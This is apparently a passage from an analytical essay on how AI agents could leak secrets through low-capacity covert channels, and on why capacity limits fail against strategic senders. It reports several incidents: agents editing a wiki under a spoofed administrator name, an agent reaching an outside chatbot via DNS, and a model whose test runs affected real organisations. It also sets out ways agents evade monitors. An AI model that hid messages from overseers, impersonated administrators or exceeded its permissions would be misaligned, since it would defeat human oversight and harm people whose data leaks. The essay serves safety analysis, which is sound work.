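Schroeder de Witt argues that the damage a channel of a few bits can do depends on who is using it. His argument concerns strategic parties, those that can reason about what the other knows and will do.

In Lampson's story, a billing program that leaks by accident has no reason to prefer one part of a customer's data over another, so most of what it leaked in ten bits would be useless fragments. A strategic sender can work out which fact would do the most damage and use all ten bits to send it. If the receiver can also tell which fact is worth sending, the sender only has to send its value, not name it. For example, the sender could use a single bit to indicate whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

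A single bit can carry an important message, as a famous signal from the American Revolution shows. One lantern in a Boston church tower was to mean that British troops were coming by land, and two that they were crossing the water. One bit was enough because the people watching for the signal already knew the question and what they would do about each answer.

A shared codebook always makes messages shorter, so this could be called mere compression. Schroeder de Witt accepts that description but thinks it misses the point. Capacity limits already account for any code the parties might use. They don't account for the sender choosing which information to keep when it compresses, and the sender can choose based on how much harm the information will cause.

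He doesn't reject capacity limits altogether. A limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could communicate.

An ordinary program meets the condition about the sender, but it is unclear whether a language model does. Sol learned to convey a secret, but the experiment gave it only one, with four possible values, and scored the team on that, so it never had to search a large record for the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which models settle on the same obvious choice in coordination games, which makes his argument plausible. However, no published experiment seems to test whether a model would use a small channel to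 send the most damaging fact it knows.

A leak takes more bits when the sender and receiver have little in common, though not always many more. Suppose the receiver can think of 16 yes/no questions that the sender might be answering. The sender needs four bits to identify the question and one to answer it. At 1.89 bits per message, that takes three messages, instead of the one needed if the receiver already knew the question. If the receiver had no idea what the questions might be, the sender would need a much longer message.

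For some secrets, ordinary limits easily meet the entropy condition. If ten bits of a random 128-bit key leak, an attacker still has 2¹¹⁸ keys to try. Model weights are safer still, because the harm depends on getting nearly all of a huge file. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the usual reasoning works when harm is spread over many bits.

It fails for facts like a diagnosis. If 1% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, the entropy of whether a particular patient has it is only 0.08 bits. A capacity limit rules out a full leak only if everything the agent sends that could bear on that patient carries less than 0.08 bits in total. The paraphrased channel in the table exceeds that total with its eighth query. Even the software that held the leak to 0.028 bits per message, by replacing each routing message with a standard name, would exceed it with the third message. The limit then no longer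 rules out a full leak, though the receiver may still not learn the diagnosis.

### A receiver who can use the bit

A leaked bit does harm only if somebody receives it, understands it, cares about it and can act on it. If a model's search query about office chairs encoded the news that a company will buy its rival, a share trader who knew the code could profit, but the search engine's staff would see only an ordinary query. Schroeder de Witt's worst case assumes a strategic receiver as well as a strategic sender, and most calls to public tools show no sign of such a receiver.

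Acting on a secret can also expose the leak. If the trader buys shares just before several announcements, investigators can examine the record of those trades and may look for the source, even if nobody finds the code. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that watching for such effects could help if they are visible in time to prevent the harm. Some may not be visible at all. An insurer that turned down an applicant because of a leaked diagnosis, for example, might never attract attention.

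Another agent is often a more worrying receiver than a stranger because it may already be in the conversation, share the sender's assumptions and have its own tools. An overseer could try to find such a receiver by posing as one of the agents and seeing who responds. But Schroeder de Witt points out that this test stops working once agents can prove their identity to each other, and the agents on OpenAI's message board had begun to sign their messages.

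He also argues that progress in AI helps leaking more than it helps prevention. Better models help the overseer to monitor messages and reduce the channel's capacity, but they also help agents to choose what to send and to agree on what it means. This seems too pessimistic for cases where the operator holds the logs and can work out the code from old messages, as Dineen and colleagues did. However, the operator can only do this after the messages have been sent, so it may catch a sender that is slowly spelling out a key, but it can't stop a fact that leaks in one message.

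He recommends designing systems so that whatever leaks cannot cause unacceptable harm. Replacing a leaked password often prevents such harm. A diagnosis or a decision to buy a company can't be replaced, so it is safer to keep such facts away from any agent that also writes to outsiders.

### Where a motive could come from

All these figures describe how much a model could leak, but a model with no reason to leak anything wouldn't use that capacity. In most demonstrations of hidden messages, prompts or training gave the model a reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, judges the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) to be low. Anthropic accepts that its models have misbehaved, but attributes this mostly to their trying to do well at the tasks they were given.

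However, trying to do well at a task can be enough of a motive. Dineen and colleagues describe a scenario in which two agents plan a military evacuation and one of them holds classified intelligence about enemy positions. Both are rewarded when people get home safely, so the agent with the intelligence has a reason to pass it on even though this could expose the source. In the simplest experiment, the researchers told the models to maximise the team's score without saying how it was calculated, and Sol still learned to communicate the secret.

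Agents also break rules to complete tasks outside such games. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and was given no other goal. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

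The agents that took over the German wiki were also trying to solve tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, quotes a description of how they made some of their edits under the name of the site's administrator. One username replaced the Latin "e" in the real name with an almost identical Cyrillic letter. The description gives no reason for the trick. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word attributes human intentions to them. A task reward can explain a leak without any wish to deceive or escape.

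A task reward, though, encourages only leaks that help with the task and go to a receiver whose response affects the score. Sol's team gained when Sol's partner learned which connection was malicious, but would have gained nothing if Sol had sent the customer's passwords to a stranger. A search company that decoded a query could not improve the model's score either. This motive therefore mainly endangers secrets that one agent holds and another could use, when the two work together repeatedly. The leaks would tend to be small, because the sender has no reason to send more than its partner needs.

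An outsider can supply a much broader motive. In a prompt injection, the attacker chooses the secret and the code, and also reads the result. This removes two of the usual obstacles to a leak, because there is already a receiver who knows how to decode the message. The model may still refuse, as happened in a third of the attacks that Revankar and colleagues tried. A monitor that reads the model's input can also find the planted instructions and the code they contain.

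A human user could do the same by asking the model to. If a company scans outgoing email but not its AI assistant's searches, an employee might use the assistant to get information past the scanner. For the operator, this is mostly the familiar problem of a dishonest employee, though the assistant gives that employee a new way to send information out.

A model might also leak information to advance its own goals, perhaps with help from other copies of itself. This would be the most dangerous motive, because the model could choose what to leak, when, and to whom, and would not need instructions that a monitor could find. It is also the motive with the least evidence. The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated on a large scale, but mostly to learn how a test was scored.

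### How much "low risk" owes to limited ability

The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the skill to undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has found no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if its models can't hide misconduct well, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

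*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had already raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give its models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than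 the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

The low rating rests mainly on the models' limited ability, so each improvement in their skills weakens the case for it. The rating might have survived such improvements if it had rested mainly on safeguards or good aims. METR had already relied on limited ability in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, part of its confidence came from the weeks that the model had been in use without a major incident. The incidents of the following months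 make that argument harder to repeat for newer models.

The review concerns catastrophe, so it gives an operator little guidance on smaller leaks. A catastrophe through these channels would probably require a model to carry out a long plan without being noticed. A model that can't do that could still leak a client's diagnosis or news of a takeover, which requires only one message and a willing receiver. Sol can already send such a message to a partner that has learned its code.

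Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current models are still relatively bad at concealing misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' reasoning. He wants developers to protect the systems that record this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system, so that agents cannot tamper with them.

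Rein links to an incident at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. That was quick compared with the message board case. But an agent making one call a minute could make 150 calls between the start of the review and the end of the run. At 1.89 bits each, those calls would carry 283 bits, enough for two encryption keys.
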